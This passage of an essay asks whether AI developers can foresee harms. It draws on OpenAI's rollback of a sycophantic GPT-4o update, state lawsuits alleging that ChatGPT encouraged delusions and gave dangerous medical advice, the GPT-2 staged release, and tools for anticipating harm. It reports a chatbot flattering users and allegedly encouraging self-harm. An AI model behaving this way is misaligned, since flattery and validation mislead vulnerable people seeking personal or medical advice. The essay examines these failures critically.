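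By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's first explanation, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. In the longer account, OpenAI added that it had not focused on how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen much less of a year earlier. It promised to test for sycophancy, let behavioural problems block a release, and give more weight to testers' judgment.

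The engineers had therefore overlooked a change in how people used the model as well as a change in how it behaved. A flattering model does much more damage to someone deciding whether to stop taking medicine than to someone asking for help with a spreadsheet.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued in October, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. The states still have to prove their allegations. If they do, the case will depend partly on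 what the company knew, which could be better evidence of its foresight than anything it has chosen to publish.

### Unable, or too busy?

There are two common explanations for harms that developers miss: developers lack the ability to foresee them, or they lack the time, incentive or authority to act on what they could foresee.

The decision to release the flattering update fits the second explanation better. OpenAI knew about sycophancy and had a rule against it, and its testers sensed that something was wrong. Like the engineers who advised against launching *Challenger*, the testers could advise but did not make the decision. But the engineers had identified the faulty part and the conditions in which it might fail, while the testers had only a feeling about the model's tone. They might have delayed the release if the decision had been theirs, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests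 that they foresaw what the model would say to a person with an eating disorder.

Hindsight also makes the testers' unease look more useful than it may have been. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about eight out of ten faulty updates and three out of ten sound ones. Among 100 updates, they would flag 8 faulty ones and 27 sound ones, so only 23% of flagged updates would be faulty. A company that held back every flagged update would delay more than three sound ones for each faulty one it caught. That could still be worthwhile, because a week's delay is much less serious than harm to millions of users. Judging the testers fairly requires knowing how often they were uneasy about updates that turned out well, and OpenAI has not said.

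GPT-2 is a better test of ability, because OpenAI had plenty of time and full control over the release. It spent nine months on the question with four outside institutions, and kept its best model back in the meantime. It still could not say when serious misuse would begin, and it gave much less attention to the risk that people might come to depend on a chatbot than to the risk that they might spread lies with one. More time would probably not have fixed this, because few people in 2019 had held a long conversation with a language model. The experts who rated the emergent misalignment results as highly surprising also had no deadline or product to sell.

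Requiring authors to write impact statements produced far more discussion of harm than before, so lack of incentive clearly mattered. But most authors spent so little time on their statements that nobody can tell how well they would have predicted harms with a week and a reward for accuracy. Even then, they might have missed many. One researcher whom Do and colleagues interviewed said it is very hard to predict problems before seeing how a system works in the real world.

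Across these cases, developers can usually name a *kind* of harm when somebody gives them a reason to, but they often don't, because nobody has. They are much worse at predicting when the harm will arrive, how large it will be, or which change will cause it, and giving them time and authority helps less with these predictions than with naming the kind of harm. The cases don't show whether other people would have done better, because nobody asked economists, superforecasters or the public to list the harms of GPT-2 in 2019 or to predict what a new reward signal would do to ChatGPT.

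### Aids to anticipation

If developers often fail to think of harms because nothing prompts them, prompting should help. Designers have produced several tools for this, including *Envisioning Cards*, which prompt a team to think about who else a product will affect, and the *Tarot Cards of Tech*, which contain questions about what could go wrong. None of the 20 researchers interviewed reported using either. Do and colleagues note that people often assume such tools work, and that the tools' effects can be difficult to evaluate.

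In *Farsight* (2024), Zijie Wang and colleagues tested a program that helps developers consider possible harms as they write instructions for a language model. It shows them news reports of related AI failures and suggests people whom their product might harm. In a study of 42 people who were building AI prototypes, those who had used the program became better at identifying possible harms on their own. Their comments also suggested that they thought more about the people who would use the product. The study did not follow their products to see which of the harms occurred.

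It is easy to lengthen a list of predicted harms without improving it. Suppose a developer lists 10 harms, and 8 harms happen, 4 of which were on the list. The list covers half of the harms that happen, and 40% of its warnings come true. If a tool helps the developer list 40 harms, including 6 of those 8, the list covers 75% of the harms that happen, but only 15% of its warnings come true. A safety team that has time to prepare for 10 problems might prefer the shorter list. In a fair test of these tools, developers would give each harm a probability and a date, and evaluators would score the answers a year or two after release.

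Outside reviewers have had a clearer effect on what gets published. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that the 2020 NeurIPS conference sent 13 papers with possible ethical problems to a group of advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven only on condition that the authors rewrote their impact statements or removed problematic data. The advisers had the authority that OpenAI's testers lacked, but they saw only papers that technical reviewers had already flagged. Nobody has checked whether the rejected papers would have done more harm than the 1,898 that the conference accepted.
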